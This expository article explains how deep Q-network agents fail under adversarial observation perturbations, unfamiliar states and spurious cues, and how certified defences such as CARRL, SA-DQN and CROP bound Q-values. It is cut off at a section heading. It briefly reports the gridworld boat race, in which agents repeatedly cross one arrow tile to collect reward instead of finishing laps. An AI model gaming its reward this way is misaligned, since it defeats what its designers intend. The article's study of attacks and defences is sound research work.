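# Finding Faults in Reinforcement-Learning Agents Before They Cause Harm: Robustness, Uncertainty and Saliency Maps for Q-Networks

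## How a Q-network chooses actions and how it goes wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Researchers have used it to train agents that play video games, control robots and hold dialogues. An agent can collect nearly all the available reward in training and still act dangerously afterwards, because something may disturb its observations, its surroundings may be new, or a cue it learned to follow may no longer indicate what matters. Engineers want to catch these faults before they cause harm. The deep Q-network, a common type of agent, is a good place to start because it assigns a number to every available action before it acts.

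### States, rewards and Q-values

Researchers usually model reinforcement learning as a Markov decision process. At each time step, the environment is in some state s and the agent takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′, partly by chance, and returns a number, the reward r. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a set of action probabilities, to each state. Often the agent receives only an observation, such as a camera image or a game screen, rather than the state. This difference becomes important when someone tampers with the observation.

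The agent is trained to achieve a high return, which is the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by γ^k if it arrives k steps from now. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and any value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kevin Murphy's textbook overview, shows the effect in a corridor of three cells with an exit at each end, where only the bottom exit gives a reward, of 1. With γ = 0 the agent ignores the future, so moving down is worth 1 in the lowest cell and every other move in the corridor is worth 0. With γ = 1, going up first from the middle cell is worth as much as going down, so the agent has no reason to prefer the shorter way. With γ = 0.9, moving down is worth 1 in the lowest cell, 0.9 in the middle one and 0.81 in the top one, so the agent does have a reason to take the shorter way.

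Those numbers are Q-values. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the total future reward an agent expects if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. Q-values obey a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state, and E denotes an average over the environment's randomness. So the value of an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. An agent with the correct Q-values needs no further planning, because it can choose the action with the highest Q-value in each state, which is called the greedy choice.

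Q-learning turns the equation into a learning rule. After each step, the algorithm compares its current estimate of Q(s, a) with the target r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) and moves the estimate towards the target. In the corridor, with every estimate starting at zero, the first run that reaches the rewarded exit sets the lowest cell's value to 1. The next run raises the middle cell to 0.9, and the one after that raises the top cell to 0.81. Updating one state's estimate from the estimate for a later state is called bootstrapping, and it spreads both good information and errors back to earlier states.

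### From a table to a network

A table of six numbers is enough for a corridor, but a game screen has far too many possible states for a table. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) replaced the table with a neural network called a deep Q-network, or DQN. Its input is the last four frames of an Atari game, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. In a single pass, the network outputs one Q-value for each action, of which there are between 4 and 18 depending on the game.

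Training alternates between acting and updating the network. At each step, the agent takes a random action with some probability, to explore, and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. Mnih and colleagues lowered that probability from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames. The agent stores each step's state, action, reward and next state as a record in a replay buffer. The algorithm then draws a small random batch of records (Mnih and colleagues used 32), computes the Bellman target for each, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between the target and the network's output.

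The draw is random because consecutive frames are so similar. Drawing at random also weakens a feedback loop that Mnih and colleagues describe. If moving left looks best, the newest data come mostly from the left side of the screen, and without the random draw the network would train on little else.

Training is also difficult because the target depends on the weights being adjusted, so each update to the network also changes its target. The standard remedy is a target network, a frozen copy of the weights that supplies the targets and that the algorithm refreshes only occasionally. When training ends, the agent stops taking random actions and always takes the action with the highest Q-value.

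Actor-critic agents, the other large family, learn action probabilities directly and also estimate how good each state is. Common examples are A2C, A3C and PPO. Much of the evidence about faults comes from these agents, but findings about actor-critic agents do not necessarily hold for Q-networks, or the reverse.

A toy car makes the greedy choice easy to follow by hand. The car observes two numbers: d, the distance to whatever lies ahead, and m, a reading from a roadside marker that has no bearing on whether driving is safe. It can drive or brake. Its network has learned

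Q(drive) = 2d + m − 0.5
Q(brake) = 0.6

At d = 0.5 and m = 0.2, the value of driving is 1.0 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.7. This is more than 0.6, so the car drives. The formula gives the marker a weight of 1 when it should be 0, and neither of the two lines shows how much experience it is based on.

### Three ways to fail

**A small change in the observation can flip the choice.** The greedy rule picks the action with the highest Q-value, so when two values are close, a slight change to the input can swap their order. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*. They trained agents on four Atari games, then altered the frames before they reached the network, leaving the game itself unchanged. For every pixel, their method computes which direction of change would most reduce the network's preference for its highest-ranked action, and shifts the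 pixel by at most ε in that direction. A greedy choice gives no usable gradient, so for the DQN they first converted the Q-values into smooth probabilities. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.001 cut the score by half or more in many cases. In their Pong example, the DQN chose a good move on the clean frame but missed the ball on the altered one.

An ordinary image file stores 256 levels of brightness, about 0.004 apart, so a change of 0.001 is lost in rounding. No human could see a change that small, but an attacker can only make it by altering the numbers after the image has become digital, not by repainting the scene. Huang and colleagues also used a cruder attack that changes a few pixels a lot, which in Pong amounts to drawing a fake ball below the real one. They found that perturbations computed on one agent often worked on another, though less well. The DQN agents were more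 susceptible than those trained with A3C or with TRPO, another method that learns action probabilities directly.

Robustness methods address this fault by training the network to withstand observation attacks or by computing a certified lower bound, which an action's Q-value provably cannot fall below anywhere within distance ε of the observation. Neither approach has fully solved the problem. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a 2023 finding by Korkmaz that even state-of-the-art robust agents remained susceptible to changes in some directions. In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (November 2026), Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng were still working out which part of one existing defence provides the protection.

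**The state is unfamiliar and the Q-values are guesses.** A network returns a number for any input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. *Fill in the Blanks* (2025), a paper on learning from a handful of demonstrations, calls the resulting mistakes extrapolation error and warns that Q-values for unseen samples may be far too high. The estimates lean upward because the Bellman target uses the maximum Q-value. Suppose two actions are both truly worth 0, and the network's estimates are off by +0.3 and −0.3. The errors average to zero, but the target uses the +0.3. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how this bias compounds, with inflated targets producing inflated estimates that are then used to compute the next targets. Experience brings the estimates back down in states the agent visits often, but not in states it has never visited.

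In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) tested agents in five-by-five grids, each with one goal and one cell of lava. Only the layout varied between grids, so the agents had already encountered lava in training. A standard DQN still walked into the lava on some unseen layouts, even after training on 1,000 others. When agents failed, they often did so by entering the lava rather than by running out of time, which would have been harmless.

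One way to measure epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from too little data, is to train several networks separately and treat their disagreement as a warning. A single network's Q-value doesn't show this uncertainty, because the network can output 0.7 whether or not it has enough data to support that estimate.

**The agent relies on a cue that was only correlated with reward.** In Atari Pong, the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below. The paddle's position is therefore a fairly good indicator of the ball's height, and earlier work found that agents learn to use it. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) build on this finding in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They edited the game's memory so that the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. This should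 not affect a player who watches the ball, but the agents perform worse when the opponent is hidden or behaves differently.

The same group made more than 200 such variations of over 33 Atari games. Most were simplifications, such as stopping the cars in a road-crossing game or removing monsters. They tested Q-networks (DQN and its relatives C51 and i-DQN) alongside PPO and IMPALA, which learn action probabilities. People with 10 to 15 minutes of practice did better on the altered version in 13 of 15 games, while the agents mostly did worse. IMPALA, the most robust of the pixel-based agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15.

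The tool for this fault is attribution, which scores each part of the input by how much it influenced the output. A picture of those scores is called a saliency map. Blüml and colleagues point out that importance maps for PPO agents in Pong highlight the ball and both paddles, so a viewer naturally concludes that the agent is watching everything relevant. The maps correctly show where the influence comes from, but they don't show that the agent uses the opponent's paddle as a substitute for the ball, which became clear only when the game was changed.

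These faults overlap in practice. Blüml and colleagues take the falling scores as proof of shortcuts, arguing that a player who had learned the real task would find the simpler game easier. But the network has also never seen a road full of parked cars, so its Q-values there may be bad guesses that don't come from any identifiable shortcut. The Pong result is more convincing than the rest because the opponent's programming supplies a specific cue and the edit breaks exactly that link. An observation attack can also provide evidence of shortcuts. A project plan from the University of Liverpool's *Improving the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* treats a network's fragility as a possible sign that it never learned what it was supposed to.

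### Robustness problems and specification problems

A trained agent can also do harm by doing exactly what its reward function rewards. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small grid environments, each with a reward function that the agent receives and a hidden performance function that captures what the designers really want. The paper calls it a specification problem when the two functions differ, and a robustness problem when they are identical but the agent still does badly.

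Their boat race illustrates a faulty specification. The designers want the agent to complete laps, and it earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. Stepping back and forth over one arrow tile earns just as much as completing laps, and both agents they tested, A2C and an improved DQN named Rainbow, learned to do that. Making the agent more certain or more robust would not help, because its values are correct for the reward it was given.

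The lava world tests robustness. The agent trains on a map with a bridge across a lava lake, then is tested on a map where the bridge is one cell over. It receives a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and −1 for each step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. On the shifted map, Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, while others kept bumping into the same wall until time ran out, for a total reward of −100.

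The flipped choice, the unfamiliar state and the misleading cue are all robustness problems, like the lava world. The reward in Pong matches what people want, which is for the agent to win points, and an agent that tracked the ball would win more of them against the altered opponent. Still, even a standard Atari agent has a slight specification problem, because its training reward is not quite the game score. Mnih and colleagues trained their DQN with every positive reward clipped to 1 and every negative one to −1, which made learning easier to tune across games but left the agent unable to tell a large reward from a small one.

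Leike and colleagues argue that specification should probably take priority because robustness problems tend to correct themselves. They reason that a more robust agent would collect more reward, whereas a faulty reward function gives the agent no incentive to repair it. That seems right, but robustness problems correct themselves only if the agent collects reward under the conditions that expose them. An agent that trains on clean frames, on one map and against one opponent, earns no extra reward for handling other conditions.

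### Why the training score does not help

A training score is an average over the states the agent visits, with the observations it receives there. Tampered frames and unvisited states don't count towards the score, so an agent could choose disastrously in all of them and score the same. Experiments support this. Huang and colleagues attacked only their best agents, those within 80% of the maximum score, and Kenton and colleagues report dangerous failures in new environments from agents that performed perfectly in the training ones.

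The training loss, which measures the gap between the network's outputs and their Bellman targets, can also be small when the Q-values are badly wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* shows this with a short calculation. Adding a constant C to every Q-value raises the network's output by C and its target by γC, so the error grows by only (1 − γ)C. With γ = 0.99, Q-values that are all 100 too high produce an error of only 1. The shift doesn't change the ranking of actions, so the agent's behavior and score stay the same, but anyone using the values to judge whether a situation was safe would be badly misled.

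The score also fails to show when an agent relies on a misleading cue, but for a simpler reason. As long as the opponent's paddle follows the ball, an agent that tracks the paddle and one that tracks the ball make much the same moves and win much the same points. Most benchmarks evaluate agents in the environment they trained in, so they cannot distinguish the two. Varying the environment can, but only for the variations someone thinks to try. Leike and colleagues acknowledged this limit in their own gridworlds, writing that a test suite can reveal a problem but cannot prove there is none. They wanted to combine testing with interpretability and formal verification, neither of which had been developed for deep reinforcement learning by 2017.

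## A collision-avoidance agent that acts on guaranteed lower bounds

*Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied a technique from formal verification to Q-networks. It described CARRL, an addition to a DQN that has already been trained. CARRL leaves the network's weights alone and changes only how the agent chooses an action. It allows for an error of up to a stated size in the observation and computes a certified, or guaranteed, lower bound on each action's Q-value. The agent then takes the action with the highest bound. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) added proofs about the choice of action and a test on Atari Pong.

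Many of the tools behind the collision-avoidance agent came from image recognition, where the usual task is to find out whether a small disturbance could change an image's label. The answer is yes, no or unsure, which is of limited use to an agent that has to act at every step, even when the answer is yes. In the tutorial *Neural Network Verification in Control*, Everett (2021) therefore asks which action is best given a known limit on the error.

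### The threat

An attacker or a poor sensor can shift the agent's observation by up to ε without changing the true state, s₀. The agent receives only the shifted observation, s_adv. Because the shift is at most ε, s₀ must lie within ε of s_adv, in a region called the ε-ball. The agent can locate this region but can't determine where in it s₀ lies.

The most damaging observation is one that makes the agent take the action with the lowest Q-value in the true state. Such an observation may not exist within the allowed perturbation, and searching for it takes a lot of computation. Lütjens and colleagues therefore approximate it with a gradient-sign attack, a targeted version of the attack Huang and colleagues used on Atari frames. The attack computes the Q-values at the true state and targets the action with the lowest one. It converts the Q-values into probabilities and measures how far these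 are from putting all the weight on the target. Then it finds the direction in which changing each input would shrink that gap, and moves every input by its full ε in that direction.

Suppose the toy car's true distance is d = 0.4 and its true marker reading is m = 0.1. Driving is then worth 0.8 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.4 and braking is worth 0.6, so the car should brake. Raising either input makes driving look better, so an attacker with ε = 0.1 adds 0.1 to both. The car observes d = 0.5 and m = 0.2, computes 0.7 for driving, and drives.

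The experiments also use sensor noise, which shifts each input by a random amount of up to σ in either direction. Noise is weaker than an attack of the same size because most random shifts fall well inside the ball, while the attack always moves the input to its edge.

### From a range of inputs to a bound on each Q-value

Ideally the agent would know the lowest Q-value that each action takes anywhere in the ball. Finding it exactly is an NP-complete problem for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and it is very slow in practice. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, cite an exact solver that can take a few hours for a single input to a network with 300 hidden units. CARRL instead adapts Fast-Lin, the method Weng and colleagues developed, which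 computes a number guaranteed to be no higher than the true minimum and takes only milliseconds for a small network.

Fast-Lin starts with an interval for each input, containing all values within ε of the observed one. Each unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum z of the inputs, and the intervals determine the lowest value l and highest value u that z can take. If l and u are both positive, the unit is active and outputs z. If both are negative, the unit is inactive and outputs 0. In both cases the unit is linear over the input intervals, so the calculation loses no precision.

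The difficulty comes from undecided units, for which l is negative and u is positive. The ReLU then has its kink inside the interval, and Fast-Lin encloses it between two parallel lines:

u/(u − l) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l)

If l = −1 and u = 3, the slope is 3/4, so the lower line is 0.75z and the upper line is 0.75z + 0.75. At z = −1 the lower line gives −0.75, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. The bound is still valid there, but it is 0.75 too low. A larger ε moves l and u further apart, which widens this gap.

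To get a lower bound on a Q-value, the algorithm uses the lower line for a unit whose output pushes the Q-value up and the upper line for a unit whose output pushes it down. It works through the network layer by layer, because the range of a later unit depends on the lines chosen for the earlier ones. At the end the whole network has collapsed into a single linear function of the input, with one row of weights A and one constant Γ for each action:

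Q(s, a) ≥ A·s + Γ for every s in the ball

Interval bound propagation, a cruder method, passes only intervals from layer to layer, without linear bounds. It is faster, but its results are looser. *DRL-Based Robust Multi-Timescale Anti-Jamming Approaches under State Uncertainty* (2025) still uses it to bound the Q-values of an agent that has to cope with jamming.

Once the bound is linear, its minimum over the ball has a closed form, so the agent needs no search:

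Q_l(s_adv, a) = A·s_adv + Γ − ‖ε ⊙ A‖_q

Here ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The subscript q marks the dual norm, which measures how far a linear function can drop between the centre of a ball and its edge. If the p-norm defines the ball, then 1/p + 1/q = 1. Lütjens and colleagues use p = ∞, which makes the ball a box and lets every input be wrong by its full ε at the same time. Then q = 1, and the deduction is the sum of each input's ε times the absolute value of its weight.

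The toy car has no ReLUs, so its bound is exact. The weights for driving are 2 and 1, so with ε = 0.1 on both inputs the deduction is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. This lowers the value of driving from 0.7 to a guaranteed 0.4. Braking is worth 0.6 for any input, so the car brakes. The 0.4 is the value of driving at d = 0.4 and m = 0.1, the state from which the attacker started.

Fast-Lin used a single number for ε, which makes sense for images because every pixel is on the same scale. A robot's observation may combine metres, angles and joint torques, and some of its entries may be known exactly, so CARRL takes a separate ε for each input. For the toy car, an ε of 0.04 on both inputs gives a deduction of 0.12 and a guaranteed value of 0.58 for driving, so the car brakes. If the marker reading is exact, part of that deduction is for an error that cannot happen. Setting the marker's ε to 0 reduces the deduction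 to 0.08 and raises the guaranteed value to 0.62, so the car drives on.

Some sensor errors, such as those that follow a bell curve, have no upper limit, so full protection would need an infinite ε. Everett and colleagues suggest setting ε to two standard deviations instead, which covers about 95% of the errors in a single reading.

### What the guarantees cover

Everett and colleagues prove three things about the choice of action, assuming that the ε in the defence matches the real size of the disturbance.

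The agent avoids an action that could turn out badly if it has a safe alternative. Suppose swerving left is worth q or less somewhere in the ball, while going straight is worth more than q everywhere in it. An agent that compares exact worst cases will never swerve left, though a plain DQN might.

CARRL compares lower bounds, which may be below the exact worst-case values. Everett and colleagues show that the agent still takes the same action as it would with the exact values if the bounds rank the actions in the same order. This is certain when no unit in the network is undecided, because the bounds are then exact. When some units are undecided, the order may change, and the evidence for those cases is experimental.

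The last is the certificate of sub-optimality, which gives the method its claim to be certified. Let a** be the action with the highest Q-value in the true state, which the agent cannot see. Then

Q(s₀, a**) − Q(s₀, a_CARRL) ≤ max Q_u(s_adv, a) − Q_l(s_adv, a_CARRL)

where Q_u is an upper bound that the algorithm computes in the same way as the lower one, and the maximum is over all actions. The left side is the price of not knowing the true state, and nobody can calculate it while the agent is running. The right side needs only the observation and the network's weights. Driving the toy car could be worth as much as 1.0, if the true inputs were d = 0.6 and m = 0.3, and braking is worth 0.6. So braking costs the car at most 0.4.

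The certificate can be much larger than the real loss because it compares the best value at one state with the worst value at another. If the marker had read 0.6 instead of 0.2, driving would be worth between 0.8 and 1.4 across the ball, against 0.6 for braking. Driving would be better everywhere, so the real loss would be 0, but the certificate would only guarantee a loss of at most 0.6. The agent has this number before it moves, so a large certificate might serve as a warning. Everett and colleagues measured collisions and reward, but not whether large certificates come before crashes.

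### Pedestrians, a balanced pole and Pong

All the experiments used DQNs. Everett and colleagues also describe a version for agents that learn action probabilities directly, where the bounds apply to the network's raw score for each action, but they report no tests of it.

The main test is a simulation of a robot and a pedestrian whose paths cross. The robot moves at 1 metre per second and chooses among 11 headings, from 30 degrees left to 30 degrees right. It earns 1 for reaching its goal, −0.25 for a collision, and 0 if it does neither in the time allowed. Its DQN has two hidden layers of 64 units and was trained for 400,000 steps on accurate observations. In the tests, the researchers disturbed only the measured position of the pedestrian, and CARRL's ε was 0 for every other input.

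With ε at 0, CARRL is identical to the plain DQN, and collisions rise steeply as the disturbance grows. In the 2019 tests, the attacks reached 0.23 metres and the noise 0.55 metres. Raising ε reduced collisions at the various levels of attack and noise, especially the strongest. Reward also rose until ε reached about 0.1 metres. When the observations were accurate, the defence lowered reward only slightly. Each result is an average over 500 episodes.

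In the second task, cartpole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Its score is the number of steps the pole stays upright, with a maximum of 200. The network is tiny, with two layers of four units. The two papers trained separate networks for this task, so their scores are not directly comparable. The table shows the cartpole scores beside one of the pedestrian runs.

| Task | Disturbance | CARRL's ε | Plain DQN | With CARRL |
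|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, one run | noise up to 0.4 m | 0.1 m | collides | reaches the goal |
| Cartpole, 2019 network | noise up to 0.25 | 0.05 | 141 | 180 |
| Cartpole, later network | attack of 0.075 | 0.1 | 105 | 200 |

The two networks had scored 199 and 200 on accurate observations, so CARRL recovered all of the score lost to the attack and about two-thirds of that lost to noise. But only in the last row is ε at least as large as the disturbance. In the two noise tests, the true state could lie well outside the ball of states that the agent was guarding against, so the proofs did not apply, and the improvement there is only an experimental result about cautious behavior. In the later tests with noise, the ε that earned the most reward was also smaller than the noise.

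Atari Pong tested the defence on a much larger network, which takes game frames as input. The attacker finds the ball in each frame and moves it down by up to 7 pixels, so a plain DQN puts its paddle too low and misses. The defence runs the DQN on every position the ball might really have, from where it appears to ε pixels higher, and picks the action with the best worst case. As Everett explains in MIT News' *Algorithm helps artificial intelligence systems dodge “adversarial” inputs*, the agent should "put the paddle in the middle of that region". Over 50 games at each setting, the score fell as the attack grew and recovered as ε increased, peaking where ε roughly equalled the attacker's shift.

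Everett and colleagues take this result to suggest that the approach can work on tasks with many inputs. The result supports the rule for choosing actions but is much weaker evidence for the bounds, because with at most a handful of ball positions to check, the program computed the exact minimum and never needed Fast-Lin. The defence was also helped greatly by knowing that the attacker would move the ball, and in which direction. Defending against an attack like that of Huang and colleagues, which changes every pixel slightly, would require bounds over thousands of inputs. Weng and colleagues report times of tens of seconds on one processor core for their largest image networks, which is too slow for a game, though later versions run faster on graphics hardware. Speed is not an obstacle for the small networks, where choosing a heading took 1.85 milliseconds with the bounds and 0.30 without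 them.

Another reason to be careful with these scores is that the gradient-sign attack is designed for an agent that follows the plain DQN rule, so it looks for the observation that would mislead an undefended agent. An attacker who knew about CARRL might do more damage. The certificate would still hold against such an attacker as long as the disturbance stayed within ε, which is the main advantage of a proof over a good test score.

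Everett and colleagues also tested CARRL with a pedestrian who deliberately walked into the robot's path, while the robot's observations stayed accurate. CARRL was not designed for this, but treating the pedestrian's position as uncertain made the robot keep a greater distance, and collisions fell. Reward improved less than it did when the observations were disturbed.

### The cost of setting ε too high

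In all three tasks, reward falls again once ε is too large. As ε increases, the robot keeps farther from the pedestrian, and at ε = 2 metres it runs away and never reaches its goal. This makes some sense under its training reward, which is 0 for running away and −0.25 for a collision.

Part of this excess caution comes from loose bounds. In one example with a large ε, Everett and colleagues sampled the ball and found a lowest Q-value of 0.3 for the sharpest right turn, but the guaranteed value was only 0.16. *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* (2020) also found Fast-Lin loose on different networks. On typical inputs, the disturbance that Fast-Lin could certify as harmless was between 4% and 69% of the size that a much slower method could certify, depending on the network.

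Tighter bounds help when ε is large. *Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Efficient Partitioning with Applications in Control Systems* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2020) divided the box of possible positions into smaller boxes and bounded each one separately, which leaves fewer units undecided. With the pedestrian's position uncertain by half a metre in each direction, the robot reached its goal in 7 seconds instead of 9 and still avoided the pedestrian. Tighter bounds make little difference when ε is small. When Everett and colleagues replaced Fast-Lin with a slower, tighter calculation, the robot chose the same heading more than 99% of the time for ε below 0.1.

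Even exact bounds would not remove the problem. A large ball contains states unlike any in the training data, where the Q-values are guesses, and a rule that uses the lowest value in the ball will tend to select the most pessimistic guess. Lütjens and colleagues think this is probably why their robot ran away. They add that a robot with perfect Q-values could still freeze or flee if every heading might lead to a collision from some state in the ball.

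An engineer therefore has to choose ε, and the experiments give only partial guidance. The best ε rises with the size of the attack, but the engineer will rarely know that size in advance. For noise, the 2019 paper found no such relation, and the later one found a weak one. Everett suggests capping ε during tuning at the value where the agent stops reaching its destination. Caution in training also appears to help only up to a point. In *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) made agents increasingly averse to risk, and the guaranteed reward rose at first, then fell as the agents became too conservative.

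### Where the proof stops

A Q-value is accurate only if the agent chooses the best action in each later state, which it may not do if its later observations are also wrong. CARRL's certificate therefore covers only the current decision, not the total reward of an episode in which the attacker interferes at every step. Later methods based on randomized smoothing, which Li and colleagues review, do bound that total.

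The more serious gap is that the proof covers only the network's outputs. To draw conclusions about the world from it, Lütjens and colleagues assume that training has made the network converge to the correct Q-values. The calculation doesn't check this assumption, so the method certifies a wrong Q-function as readily as a correct one.

The toy car's Q-function is wrong because it counts the irrelevant marker. At d = 0.5 and m = 0.6, it values driving at 1.1, and with ε = 0.1 CARRL guarantees at least 0.8. Braking is worth 0.6, so the car drives. But even if both readings are accurate, the correct value of driving is 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the car should have braked. CARRL calculated the lower bound correctly, but from a Q-function that overestimates the value of driving.

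Everett and colleagues acknowledge the problem and consider a simple correction. If every Q-value is within α of the correct one, subtracting α from each lower bound and adding α to each upper bound makes the bounds valid for the correct values. This widens the certificate by 2α, but the agent still takes the same action because every action's guaranteed value falls by α. The choice could change only if the allowance for error differed between actions, with a larger deduction where the network has had less training. Everett and colleagues leave open how to do that with a guarantee. CARRL's inputs are the weights and the observation, and neither records which states the network was trained on.

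## Training a Q-network to withstand attack, and where the protection comes from

An alternative to CARRL's cautious way of choosing actions is to train the network so that small changes in the observation don't change its choice. If that works, the agent can keep the fast greedy rule. Some defences combine special training with a cautious rule for choosing actions, and a study from November 2026 separated the two parts of one such defence to find out which provides the protection.

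### The attacker's own decision problem

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) modelled attacks on an agent's observations as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. At every step, an attacker shows the agent a state from a permitted set B(s), usually the ε-ball around s, instead of the true state s.

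Once training ends, the agent's policy is fixed and the attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process. The attacker's state is the true state, its action is the observation it shows the agent, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Each observation leads the agent to an action, and each action leads to a next state with known probabilities, so the attacker can plan ahead. It may let the agent make a good move now to steer it into a bad state ten steps later, which a gradient attack on a single frame cannot do. Because the problem is a Markov decision process, an optimal attacker exists that needs no randomness, and ordinary reinforcement learning can train a strong one.

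The agent's problem is harder than the attacker's. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions, in which the attacker can show the agent any state in place of the true one. With γ = 0.99, the policy that is best without an attacker is worth 100 from every state, but the attacker reduces that to 0. Choosing actions by coin flip is worth 50 with or without the attacker, because it ignores the observation. Always taking the first action is worth 100 from two of the states and 0 from the third. They prove that in this example no policy based only on the current observation is best from every state, and suggest that policies with memory might do better.

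### SA-DQN: a penalty for choices that flip

Their method for Q-networks, SA-DQN, adds a penalty to the usual training loss. Let a* be the action with the highest Q-value at the true state s. The penalty for that state is

max{ max [ Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) ], −c }

where the inner maximum is over every observation ŝ in B(s) and every action a other than a*, and c is a small positive constant. The penalty is large when some observation in the ball makes another action look much better than a*. Once a* leads by at least c everywhere in the ball, the penalty stops falling and training has no reason to widen the lead.

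In the attack that made the toy car drive when it should have braked, driving appeared to be worth 0.7 and braking 0.6, so the penalty is 0.1. Training can reduce this penalty by shrinking the weight on the irrelevant marker, but also by shrinking the weight on the distance, which the car needs. Because a* is the network's own choice, the penalty protects that choice equally whether it is right or wrong.

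Finding the worst observation in the ball requires either a gradient search or bounds similar to Fast-Lin's. The bounds can also be used to certify the chosen action a*. It is certified if the upper bound on Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) is 0 or less for every other action a, because then no observation in the ball can change the choice.

The Atari scores are from 2020 and mainly of historical interest. The attack shifted each pixel by at most 1/255, one level of brightness. In Pong, it cut a standard DQN's score from 21, the maximum, to −21, the minimum. SA-DQN kept its 21 points whether it was trained with bounds or with gradient search, but every action in the test games was certified for the version with bounds and none for the other. In RoadRunner, the version with bounds lost no points to the attack, although only 47.5% of its actions were certified. So withstanding the attacks in a test doesn't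 prove that an agent will withstand others.

If every action in a run is certified, the total reward is certified too, because the attacker can't change any of them. Otherwise, certifying the reward requires checking every run the attacker could cause. With two possible actions at each of 30 uncertified steps, there are more than a billion such runs.

### CROP: certificates from added noise

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, certified both single actions and total reward by smoothing. The agent adds random Gaussian noise of size σ to its observation many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and averages the Q-values. Two nearby observations produce largely overlapping sets of noisy copies, so the average changes slowly even if the network's own output is jagged. The choice of action therefore cannot change within a distance

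r = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂) ]

Here q₁ and q₂ are the averaged Q-values of the best and second-best actions, on a scale where 0 is the network's lowest possible output and 1 its highest, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1, q₁ = 0.7 and q₂ = 0.6, the radius is about 0.014. More noise increases the factor in front but also brings q₁ and q₂ closer together, so the best σ depends on the game. The guarantee applies to the smoothed agent, not the original network, and holds only with high confidence, because the averages come from a finite sample and Wu and colleagues estimate the network's output range from sample states.

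One of their methods applies the same idea to the total reward over a whole episode. It runs the agent many times with noise and records the scores. An attacker who shifts each of H observations by up to ε shifts the whole sequence by at most ε√H. With σ = 0.1, ε = 0.01 and 100 steps, the median score in attacked runs is at least the 16th-percentile score from the noisy runs. For an episode of 10,000 steps, the same bound holds only for attacks a tenth as large.

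Their other main method searches a tree. For each state, it computes how large an attack must be before the agent might take its second-best action, then its third-best, and so on. It follows every branch that an attack of size ε could lead to and reports the lowest total reward. This works only in deterministic environments.

Wu and colleagues applied these methods to nine ways of training Q-networks. In Freeway, the minimum score guaranteed by the tree search equalled the score under a real attack over a wide range of ε. In Pong, the guarantee was useful only for small attacks. The certified radius in Pong also rose and fell in a regular cycle during play, so an engineer could identify the fragile frames before the agent moved.

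### Keeping track of the possible states

All of these methods use only the current observation. An agent that remembers its earlier observations and actions can rule out many of the states in the ball. In 2024, Sun and Zheng used this idea in a defence called belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning. Venkatesh and colleagues, including Sun and Zheng, analysed the components of this method in November 2026.

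The belief M is the set of true states that are still possible. At the start of an episode it contains every state, and the agent updates it in two stages:

The filtering step computes M′ = M ∩ B(s̃), which removes every state in M that is too far from the observation s̃. The propagation step then forms the next M from every state that the chosen action can lead to from some state in M′.

Filtering never removes the true state, provided that the attacker stays within ε and the agent knows how the environment behaves. The agent then applies the maximin rule: it finds each action's lowest Q-value over the remaining states and takes the action whose lowest value is highest. CARRL applies the same rule to the whole ε-ball, using a guaranteed bound on each action's lowest Q-value.

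Suppose the toy car's marker reading is exactly 0.2 and its distance reading can be wrong by up to 0.1. The car observes d = 0.5, so the true distance is between 0.4 and 0.6. Driving is worth at least 0.5 over that range, and braking is worth 0.6, so the car brakes. Now suppose the car also observed 0.67 one step earlier and has since driven exactly 0.1. The earlier reading puts the current distance between 0.47 and 0.67. Together, the two readings put it between 0.47 and 0.6. Driving is worth at least 0.64 over this narrower range, so the car drives on.

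Sun and Zheng's method uses the worst case in two places. One is the choice of action. The other is the Bellman target in training, which becomes

r + γ · max min Q(m, a′)

with the maximum over next actions a′ and the minimum over the states m that are still possible. If the pessimistic target alone made the Q-values robust, an engineer could train this way and then use the cheap greedy rule.

### Swapping the test rules

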